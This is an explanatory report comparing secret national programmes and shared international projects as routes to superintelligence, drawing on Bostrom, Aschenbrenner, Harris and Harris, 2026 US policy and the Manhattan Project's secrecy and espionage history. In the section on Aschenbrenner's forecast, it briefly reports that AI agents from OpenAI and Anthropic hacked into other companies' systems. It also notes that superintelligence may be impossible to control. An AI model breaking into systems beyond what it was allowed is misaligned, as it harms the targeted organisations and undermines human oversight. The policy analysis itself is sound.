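# Secret national programmes and shared international projects as routes to superintelligence

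## What are the two routes, and what does "secret" mean here?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nobody has built it yet. Private companies build the most capable AI systems today, but governments could take over the work in two ways. In a national programme, one government owns or directs the effort to build superintelligence. In a shared project, several governments fund and oversee the effort together. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organisation Forethought counts a project as international only if several governments sponsor it and "meaningfully" oversee it. This definition excludes projects that allies help fund but the host country alone controls.

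A national programme can be open and a shared one secret, although people who compare the two routes often assume the reverse. Secrecy can also take different forms, since a government might hide how a machine works or hide that anyone is building it.

### The basic terms

Many proposals treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, as the step before superintelligence. Definitions of AGI vary, and Forethought's is much stricter than some others. It requires a system that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. The difference could matter in law, since a treaty on AGI needs a way to decide when AGI has arrived. Forethought's draft treaty leaves that decision to an expert committee.

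Developers train these systems by running very large amounts of data through a program and adjusting its internal numbers, called model weights, until it performs well. Together, the weights make up the trained system. Training and running a system both take compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres. A frontier training run produces a system at or beyond the most capable level anyone has yet reached. It takes a great deal of compute, but the resulting weights are a set of files, and anyone who copies them has the system without paying for the training.

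An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that would follow if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, and each generation of systems built a better one in less time. Forethought illustrates the scale people have in mind with a gain in algorithmic efficiency of five orders of magnitude within a year, which would let a developer get the same performance from a hundred-thousandth of the compute. A government that took the idea seriously would have to think a gain of this size possible, though the figure is not a forecast.

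Superintelligence could do scientific and military research itself, so its first owner might make advances within months that would take rivals years to match. During an intelligence explosion, even a short head start could grow, perhaps into a decisive lead, which is one large enough for the owner to impose its will on every rival.

Both steps are conjecture. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) predicted that superintelligence would bring explosive progress in every field of science and technology, but nobody can test this in advance. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on the dangers of a race between states, lists a decisive military advantage for the first builder among the assumptions that make racing look attractive. If progress were slow, or if rivals could quickly copy each advance, the lead might never become decisive, and who built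 the first system would matter much less.

### "Super Intelligence" as an official name

Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has had another meaning in the United States. On 22 September, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, reports, websites and policy documents.

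Section 3 of the order (reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*) gives "Super Intelligence" the scope that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal statute. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises that scope as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set, so a program that recommends films counts as Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute and puts no duty on private parties. The order did give the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. Trump has since said publicly that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term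 mandatory, but he did not explain for whom, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* reported.

The two uses of the word are easy to confuse. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The name alone is not evidence that the United States has started a programme to build superintelligence. Likewise, when the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government rejects "a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", he was using the new name for AI in general. Below, "superintelligence" in lower case keeps its older meaning, and capitals mark the government's term.

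### Bostrom's case for collaboration

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to shape the current form of the question of who should build superintelligence and whether they should do it together. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 28* (2015), a guide to the relevant chapter for an online reading group, sets out his reasoning with page references.

Suppose several teams are close to success and the first to finish will take most of the gains. Bostrom models each team's performance as its capability, which includes luck, minus a penalty for the precautions it takes. A team that stops to test its system may lose to one that does not, so every team has a reason to take less care than it would alone. If the teams collaborated, they would no longer have this reason to hurry. Bostrom expected collaboration to bring more safety work and slower progress, which would leave more time for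 considered responses. He also expected more sharing of safety ideas, less damage from conflict over the race, and a fairer division of the results. He thought governments might find the division easier to agree on than it sounds, because extra wealth is worth less to someone who already has plenty, though he allowed that this could fail if wealth came to buy something like extra years of life. The best time to agree on a division is early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most from it, but few people think the project important at that stage. As a modest first step, Bostrom therefore proposed the common good principle, under which developers should build superintelligence "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and in keeping with widely shared ethical ideals.

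Grace found a gap in the model. If precautions only held a team back, no team would take any, with or without competition. But the winner has to live with the result, and a team that skips every precaution may be racing for something worthless. Competition would then push safety below the level everyone would prefer, without necessarily pushing it to zero. This weakens the most alarming version of the argument, but the rest still holds because each team still gains from skipping a precaution and shares the resulting danger with everyone else.

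Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in the same guide, questioned a more basic assumption behind many of Bostrom's proposals, that AI will become easy to improve at the crucial stage. If building AI is instead "a long and incremental slog", a highly secretive international effort makes less sense. Brundage also questioned whether safety and speed conflict, because customers may reward careful firms and some kinds of AI may need long cooperation with people to work at all. These points don't refute Bostrom, but they show how much his case depends on rapid progress in the final stage and a large reward for finishing first, the same two conditions that would make a decisive lead possible.

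### Ownership and visibility

Brundage's phrase "highly secretive international effort" fairly describes what Bostrom had in mind. Bostrom thought a joint project might deserve security so strict that it would be hard to achieve, with almost complete isolation from the rest of the world.

Later writers have tended to argue by analogy. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) lists the usual analogies: a "Manhattan Project for AI", a "CERN for AI" and an "Intelsat for AI" (after the international satellite organisation). These analogies blur the distinction between ownership and secrecy. The Manhattan Project and CERN, for example, differ in both the number of owners and how much outsiders can see, but a project with one owner or several could be either secret or open.

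| | Outsiders see little | Outsiders see a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| **One state owns the project** | The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States | Apollo, the US programme that landed people on the Moon |
| **Several states own the project** | MAGIC, a proposed consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both feats of national organisation, but they are close to opposites as models of how much the public may know. American officials nonetheless cite them as though they were the same sort of thing. ExecutiveGov reported that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, named both in a single sentence when he presented the Genesis Mission, a government programme to apply AI to science.

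Ownership determines who makes the decisions and who benefits. Bostrom points out that if the United States alone owned a project, the 95.8 per cent of the world's people who live elsewhere would have no stake and no say. He does not take for granted that even American voters would keep control of it. Who can check the work, object to it in time or copy it depends on the project's visibility.

A project can be jointly owned and still be hidden from outsiders, as the proposed Multinational Artificial General Intelligence Consortium (MAGIC) shows. Its members would forbid all advanced AI development outside the consortium, which would operate behind very strong security. Member governments would share oversight, but a country that stayed out might see as little of the work as it would of a foreign weapons laboratory.

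Still, the number of owners does affect what stays hidden. Each government that joins a project can claim access to its work, even if that government was previously a rival. Each new member also brings more people who could leak or steal information. When Forethought compares an international project with a purely American one, it counts as a disadvantage that more participants could make information harder to protect.

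### Secrecy of content and secrecy of existence

"Outsiders see little" is a loose description, because a project can reveal some things and hide others. Bostrom's earlier paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate choices. A developer could, for example, publish its safety methods but keep its code secret.

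The most useful distinction for judging a superintelligence project is between secrecy of content and secrecy of existence. Secrecy of content means keeping the designs, code and model weights of a publicly known project from outsiders. Secrecy of existence means hiding that the project exists, or how far it has got.

Forethought's plan for an international project is an example of secrecy of content. A treaty would create the project, so the world would know that it existed, who belonged to it and how they voted, but the weights would be secret. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt them and give each founding member a part. Two-thirds of the founding members would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole. One aim is to stop other states from stealing the weights and unsafely building more advanced systems from them. Another is to stop the United States, which would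 host half of the data centres, from taking the finished system for itself.

The US government kept the very existence of the Manhattan Project secret. Bostrom notes in his 2025 paper that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of it, and even they received minimal information. Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Franklin Roosevelt died.

A supporter of strict oversight can accept secrecy of content because of the harm that theft of the weights could do. A rival would gain the product of an enormous training run and could drop all of the original developer's precautions. The theft would also shorten the developer's lead, leaving it less time to go slowly, and nobody could recall the copies once they were circulating. Preventing theft does not require the developer to hide its budget, purpose or safety test results from its supervisors.

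Keeping a project's existence secret can also protect it, because rivals that do not know about it will not try to steal from it, sabotage it or outrun it. But secrecy also stops others from restraining the project. Legislators cannot question its budget, inspectors cannot ask to visit, and foreign governments cannot propose terms. The effect is much the same when a government announces a programme but conceals its progress. Overseers then know whom to ask, but during an intelligence explosion an accurate answer could be badly wrong within a few months.

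The two kinds of secrecy are hard to separate in practice. Measuring a system's capabilities requires testing it, and a thorough test can expose some of what the developer wants to protect. A government could let cleared inspectors examine the system without publishing their findings, but it could also use the risk of theft as an excuse to admit nobody. So a promise to hide only the content offers little assurance unless someone outside the project's chain of command can inspect the system.

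### Who builds the leading systems now

At the end of 2026, companies build the most capable AI systems. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, credited American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and innovation. The order asked companies to voluntarily show the government their new frontier models for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Trump and the leaders of six companies also signed voluntary commitments on controls and audits.

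Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no national government or international organisation was running a frontier AGI effort, "at least as far as is publicly known". The qualification is necessary because outsiders could not distinguish a successfully hidden programme from the absence of one.

Either government route would change who is in charge, but private companies might still do the development work. Forethought's international project would contract it out to firms such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and a national programme could do the same. Bostrom has moved somewhat away from the joint project he discussed in 2014. He now tentatively favours a model in which companies keep building AGI, investors and governments around the world buy shares in them, and the host state sets the rules. He favours this largely because governments might take a long time to agree on a fully inclusive international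 project, and AGI may arrive soon.

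## Why do some people want a national programme, and is any government running one?

Supporters of a national programme believe superintelligence will determine which states are militarily strong. They think private companies should not command it and cannot protect it from foreign spies. Some of them expect the United States to start such a programme by 2028. None of the US initiatives described below, up to December 2026, is an effort to build superintelligence, although officials compare one to the Manhattan Project. The evidence American advocates cite about China is weaker and is more about what China could do than what it is doing.

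### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and that superintelligence would follow by 2030. He called this a forecast more than a recommendation and said he would almost never favour heavy government involvement in an industry. But most of his reasons for expecting a project are also reasons for wanting one.

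Aschenbrenner's argument begins with military power. Superintelligence could invent new weapons and hack computer systems at a superhuman level, and he thinks it will probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He worries, for example, that swarms of stealthy drones could destroy the country's nuclear forces in a surprise attack. He reasons that no government would leave the technology to a start-up if a lead of a few months could decide a war.

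Aschenbrenner also doubts that a company could keep the technology to itself. He expects China's intelligence service to make stealing the model weights its top priority. To prevent this, a developer would have to vet its researchers strictly, monitor them constantly, move them into rooms built for classified work and defend its data centres against physical attack. He thinks a company probably cannot do this without the intelligence agencies' help, and that security is "in some sense" reason enough for a government project.

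He would worry even about a company with perfect security, because its chief executive would command the most powerful weapon in existence. He thinks such a person could overthrow the US government without the cooperation of the company's staff, since AI would have replaced most of them. The US military could also seize power today, but he argues that it is held back by laws, courts and habits, such as generals refusing illegal orders, that have lasted for hundreds of years, and that company boards have no such record.

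Aschenbrenner's last main argument is about safety. Competing companies may rush through an intelligence explosion, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to take precautions. He thinks regulation would be too slow for the decisions involved. In his example, tests on the newest system are ambiguous and a three-month delay would give researchers more confidence in it, but intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The project must decide whether to wait. He is not confident that a government would decide well, but he is confident that competing start-ups would do worse. Merging the American companies would end the pressure they put on each other, but it would not remove the pressure from China in this example.

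He expects the project to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than a government laboratory. The companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay for trillions of dollars' worth of chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He admits that private companies would have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since the firms that make parts of nuclear weapons never possess a finished one. He wants to hide the project's content but not its existence. In a footnote, he says the country probably shouldn't hide the project from Congress, as it hid the atomic bomb, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

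Aschenbrenner proposes including US allies through a pact like the Quebec Agreement, in which Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt secretly pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Britain, Japan and South Korea might join the development. Other countries, including non-democracies, would receive peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. He says that allies would provide "helpful checks and balances", but does not say what they could veto. Without real veto powers, they would be partners in a national programme, which is not a shared project by Forethought's definition.

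It is too early to judge the forecast. Aschenbrenner expected the government to move late and then suddenly, as it did with Covid and the atomic bomb. After Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner thought one of the shocks that might prompt the government to act was AI that hacks critical systems on its own, and this has partly happened. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The government has so far responded with voluntary commitments and a task force.

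### Espionage and sabotage

The idea gained some official support in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI (Chessen and Martell, 2025, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*). The commission only advises Congress, which did not have to follow the recommendation.

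*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), published five months later, is the most detailed attempt to work out what such a programme would need. It draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence officers, AI researchers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. Its central finding is that the Chinese state has "almost certainly" penetrated the leading American AI companies. Harris and Harris add that, because US agencies do not spy on American companies, Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than Washington does.

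Much of the report's evidence comes from unnamed insiders. Some said that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and one described a running joke that his company was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Outsiders can't check these accounts, and the published text has redactions. The public cases Harris and Harris list are easier to assess. A Chinese group sent targeted phishing emails to OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted data. These cases make the general danger credible, but none is a proven theft of a frontier model's weights.

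Harris and Harris also describe how theft and sabotage could work together. In their scenario, Chinese agencies notice that an American company is close to superintelligence. They steal what they need to reproduce the work, then quietly sabotage the company's remaining efforts while Chinese firms use the stolen technology to complete the work themselves. On this account, American companies have no real lead to protect until somebody secures them, and racing faster may only help China reach superintelligence sooner.

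A government project would have some of the same weaknesses. American data centres depend on components made in China, many of which an attacker could use for surveillance or sabotage, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan. Moving that production to the United States would take years. Harris and Harris therefore warn that a programme built with today's parts could bring Chinese "trojan horses" into its most sensitive buildings. They also recommend many steps the government could take without starting a full national project.

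The evidence on espionage supports government protection of AI companies more directly than government ownership, because an intelligence agency can vet a company's employees without owning the company. To justify ownership, supporters need Aschenbrenner's other claim, that nobody should privately command a weapon of this kind. Harris and Harris think a national project would need checks like those on nuclear weapons, so that no person or group could use the system alone. They also acknowledge that superintelligence may be impossible to control, in which case moving it to a government site would not make it safe.

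### Apollo instead of Manhattan

Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, also want a large national effort, but an open one. They estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost about 0.4 per cent of American output a year, which would be about $100 billion today. They stress that the military ran the Manhattan Project in secret to build one kind of bomb, while civilians ran Apollo more openly and its technology had many uses.

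They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology whose benefits go mainly to the country that applies it most widely, not a "wonder weapon" that wins a contest simply by existing. Their programme would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, and pay for technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also fund safety research, energy and the protection of costly models from theft. They argue that secrecy would hinder much of this, because people are slow to adopt a technology they distrust. They cite nuclear power as a warning, since by their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years and still suffers from its association with the bomb.

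Chessen and Martell also doubt that the United States would win a Manhattan-style race, because success would depend heavily on building power stations and data centres quickly, which China does well, and because knowledge of the underlying methods has been spreading worldwide since 2017. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likewise thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

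The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is mainly about whether the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive lead. If it would, wide access to the technology might help rivals catch up when the lead matters most. If it wouldn't, secrecy would give up much of the economic gain to protect an advantage that rivals would erode anyway. The history of most earlier technologies supports Chessen and Martell, but none of those technologies could do the research needed to improve itself.

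Someone could also agree with Aschenbrenner that AI will matter enormously in war and still doubt that the state must take it over. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet governments mostly buy these from private firms. Even a stealth bomber comes from a largely open industrial base, and only the last few stages of production are secret. Nuclear weapons are the exception because the state controls nearly the whole production chain. If an AI model is a raw material that becomes a weapon only when the military adds secret data and tools, the government can guard those additions and leave the rest of the industry alone.

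How well this works depends on how much a model can do without such additions, and recent evidence somewhat favours Aschenbrenner. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its Claude model had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and the White House saw no immediate and widespread threat. Still, a company's model produced a finding that matters to national security without any secret military component. A government therefore has a reason to see such results early, and it can do so without owning the company.

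### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the American programme that sounds most like a new Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, and the Department of Energy leads it. The US government describes its urgency and ambition as comparable to the Manhattan Project's, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu.

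The purpose of Genesis is to speed up science. It connects AI models, supercomputers and the national laboratories so that AI can read the literature, suggest hypotheses, design experiments and operate equipment. The projects cover fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing. Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge, told an audience in November 2026 that the country spends $1 trillion a year on research and development and that Genesis should double the productivity and impact of that money within a decade, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

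Reports of the budget vary. CoinGeek, citing the news agency UPI, put it at $1 billion, half of it from Japan. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion across 278 projects. By November there were 297 projects, and Gil said that partners had contributed $2.5 billion in computing resources and technology. These sums probably cover different things, so they shouldn't be added together.

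Japan was the first foreign partner in Genesis. Besides money, it is to contribute expertise in quantum technology, nuclear fusion and biotechnology, and in return it gets access to American data and technology. Money and expertise alone do not make Genesis a shared project, and CoinGeek mentions no Japanese share in running it.

Judging by its participants, Genesis is far from a secret weapons project. More than 5,000 teams applied to the Department of Energy, which announced the winners publicly. According to Huxiu, universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, national laboratories lead 87 and companies lead only 19. Teams typically own their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them. Genesis spreads money across hundreds of teams with different goals, whereas the Manhattan Project concentrated secret work on one goal. Huxiu stresses that training a bigger chatbot is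 not one of Genesis's goals.

The agency that looks after US nuclear weapons takes part in Genesis, and some of the projects concern national security, so parts of the work may well be classified. The programme also gives the government supercomputers, trained staff and working relationships with AI companies. A later national superintelligence project could use all of these, though nothing in Genesis's published aims suggests that one is planned.

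### Oversight without ownership

The other American initiatives leave development to the companies. The executive order of June 2026 allows the government 30 days to review a new model, down from 90 in an earlier proposal, according to CoinGeek. The review is voluntary, and it gives officials an early look at a finished model but no say in how the company trains it. The order also creates a clearinghouse for security weaknesses in AI models.

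The Super Intelligence Force's membership might suggest something more ambitious. Besides Clayton, the director of national intelligence, it includes the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the director of the government's personnel office. Trump tasked the group with "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in AI, and it reports to him and his chief of staff. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* pointed out that the announcement did not specify what authority the group would have.

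The group's first assignment is to study the risks and opportunities of AI and, within 120 days, write a report recommending what part the federal government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", and the argument for a national programme starts from a similar premise. The group's recommendations could therefore matter, but it does not build anything.

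Later steps have also concerned supervision and law enforcement. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate prosecutions and help protect American AI from foreign misuse, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On 3 December administration officials met the companies that had signed September's voluntary accord on controls and audits. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such deadlines would make little sense if the government were about to take over the work, though officials could quickly change their minds after a serious incident.

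### The debate over nationalisation

Since the middle of 2026, people with very different politics have called for public ownership of AI companies, but few of them want what Aschenbrenner wants. In June Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Trump told reporters that such a partnership would be "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders went further and proposed that the public own half of each large AI company.

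Adam Thierer replied to both in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns a company outright, from "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing, and he rejects them all. He argues that societies discover which ideas work through competition among firms, and that a government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and would do so for political reasons. Thierer thinks broad taxes and general regulation could deal with the real concerns.

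This is a strong reply to people who mainly want a share of the profits, because a tax can raise money without putting officials in charge of research. It is a weaker reply to Aschenbrenner. If one company's system could overpower the state, the benefits of competition would not settle who should command it. Thierer's objection to concentrated political control would then also be a strong reason against a government project, but he would still have to explain why a private owner was safer.

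Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, makes the left-wing version of the argument about command. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to seize the AI companies without compensation using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and its control a question of sovereignty. Unlike Aschenbrenner, he is also alarmed that the industry is becoming part of the security state. Confiscation could bring the industry and the security state closer together, unless Congress kept the companies away from the military and intelligence agencies.

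Others want something between private control and state ownership. Kim's model, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public corporation that came to run dams and power stations after Congress refused to let Henry Ford have them in the 1920s. A similar body might manage computing capacity, electricity and data, along with AI models for national defence and codebreaking. Kim also mentions "golden shares", which would let a government veto a company's decision when public safety was at risk. These would address part of Aschenbrenner's worry about chief executives without creating a government laboratory, but officials would need to learn of a dangerous decision in time to block it.

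The companies themselves have asked for regulation. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) notes that neither Dario Amodei of Anthropic nor Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed nationalisation in September. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, accused them of inviting the government in to shift their legal liabilities. In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei suggested that the government should have the power to block the training or release of a model, and that companies should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", since large companies can afford rules that would ruin small ones. Ya Libnan reported in early December that no new law had followed the September appeals.

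Some members of Congress don't want anyone to build superintelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills to halt the training of systems that use more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal safety review is working, as Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a permanent ban on superintelligence. The Sanders and Casar bills are still in committee, but Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. A ban that also applied to the government would rule out a national programme, so Congress may obstruct the project that the Commission urged it to fund two years earlier.

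### What is known about China

American advocates often justify a national programme by pointing to China. Harris and Harris cite Chinese announcements of about $250 billion in infrastructure investment, adjusted for China's lower prices. They say this "could be viewed as" a first decisive move towards a nationally coordinated superintelligence strategy. The investment could also be preparation for using ordinary AI throughout the economy, which would require data centres too.

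Chessen and Martell add that China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and is expanding its annual power generation five times as fast as the United States. The added electricity would help it power a very large project, but factories and cities need electricity too. American export controls limit China's access to the best chips, although it can partly compensate by using more of the older ones and running them more efficiently.

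The evidence cited here supports large investment, capable Chinese companies and persistent espionage. It doesn't show that the Chinese government owns or directs an effort to build superintelligence, though it can't rule out a hidden programme. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that Beijing would probably have launched a formidable effort by the time Washington became alarmed. A 2017 claim that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" doesn't settle what exists now.

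Investment may also be a poor guide to a government's plans if the sabotage scenario is right. A government that planned to steal a nearly finished American system would need good spies, enough compute to run it, and companies able to finish it, but not a huge programme of its own beforehand. China could have the spies, compute and companies without having decided to build superintelligence.

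## What did secrecy do to the Manhattan Project?

The US Army took over work on an atomic bomb in 1942 and hid the project's existence until the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Historians can now compare what the project's leaders believed about its secrecy with what was happening. The secrecy worked well against American legislators and probably against Germany, but it failed against the Soviet Union.

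### Half a million workers, seven legislators

The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in June 1944. Turnover was high, and Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates from a once-secret personnel report that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, roughly one American in 250. The project cost about $2 billion, a little under 1 per cent of American spending on the war.

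Security officers doubted that they could completely hide such a large project. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, they concentrated on keeping useful details secret. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or uranium, and most complied. Steven Aftergood's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) describes how agents even investigated sermons. Several clergymen in the South had preached about the power of uranium-235, and the agents traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college.

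The War Department first paid for the bomb with money that Congress had voted for army engineering, but by early 1944 it needed too much money to keep doing so. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held that nobody, including members of Congress, should have access to its secrets merely because of their office. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, therefore briefed only three leaders of the House in February and four senators in June. Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson explains that she searched the floor debates and found nobody who had questioned the appropriation.

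The usual count of seven informed legislators is slightly too low. Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) wrote in a memo that officials had also mentioned the project "in a general way" to a House subcommittee in closed sessions. But members who asked questions learned little. Stimson turned away Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating government waste. Representative Albert Engel had more success. In February 1945 he refused to accept the War Department's funding request without more information, and in May Groves gave him and four colleagues a two-day tour of the uranium works in Tennessee.

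Truman became president on 12 April 1945. Stimson mentioned the bomb to him soon afterwards but did not explain it fully until 25 April, 15 weeks before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* says that their meeting that day lasted no more than 45 minutes and that Truman kept interrupting while he read a 23-page paper from Groves. Wellerstein argues, against most scholars, that in late July Truman still mistakenly believed the target would be "a purely military one". If Wellerstein is right, secrecy had left the only elected official who could stop the attack too little time to understand it.

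### Compartmentalisation

Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". Under the project's rules, people could have only the information they needed for their jobs, and they worked in small teams that could not discuss their work with other teams. The Army applied the same idea to its factories. Officials divided the blueprints so that nobody could work out the whole design, and they told plant managers to split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At one uranium plant, they gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making.

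Some scientists thought compartmentalisation badly slowed the work. Leo Szilard, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that it had delayed the work by 18 months. He said researchers failed to realise they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs, because the people who held the relevant facts could not compare them. Edward Condon left Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, after a month. He complained of doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". But Groves believed the rules made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work.

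Szilard was one of the system's fiercest critics, so his figure may be too high. James Franck, another physicist at Chicago, was more sympathetic to the Army. He accepted that its officers had to be strict, but he still thought the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

The exception that Groves allowed at Los Alamos is better evidence of secrecy's effects than anyone's recollections. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted that his scientists had to talk to each other, and he started a weekly colloquium. Groves objected, and the two men compromised by admitting scientific staff but not technicians, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Ben Diven, who worked there, recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that hundreds of people could attend and discuss anything.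 But Groves still banned a few subjects, including production schedules, which Los Alamos needed for its own planning. The guards, fences and censored mail also remained. Still, the laboratory with some of the hardest scientific problems had to relax the rule against sharing information, which suggests that applying it fully would have hindered the work.

### What the spies gave the Soviet Union

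Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet agents detailed information about the design of the plutonium bomb, which he worked on. The bomb relied on implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a nuclear chain reaction starts. Fuchs had been helping the Soviets since September 1941, before he came to America, according to a Soviet file cited in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs*. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at the laboratory, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944. The Department of Energy describes his information on implosion as less detailed than Fuchs's but important as confirmation. Neither man knew that the other was a spy, so Moscow could compare two independent accounts.

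The Army's agents broke up Soviet spy networks at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, but they learned of the espionage at Los Alamos only after the war. During the war, the project's leaders thought their security was working. According to an internal history written in 1944, quick action had stopped any substantial loss of information (Aftergood, 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). The public did not learn of a fourth spy at Los Alamos, the army technician Oscar Seborer, until 2019, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

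Stricter compartments might have limited what Hall could learn, but they would have limited Fuchs much less. Any project has to trust some people with its central secrets, and the laboratory says Fuchs knew as much as anyone about the implosion bomb because he had played a major part in developing it.

Estimates of how much the spies saved the Soviet Union vary. Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the Soviet programme, put it at "one or two years at most" in an interview described in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). He pointed out that his colleagues still had to work everything out and make the explosives, reactors and plutonium. The American historian John Earl Haynes gives the spies more credit, saying in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spies* that the Soviets avoided the Americans' dead ends and so needed only a fraction of the money, time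 and manpower.

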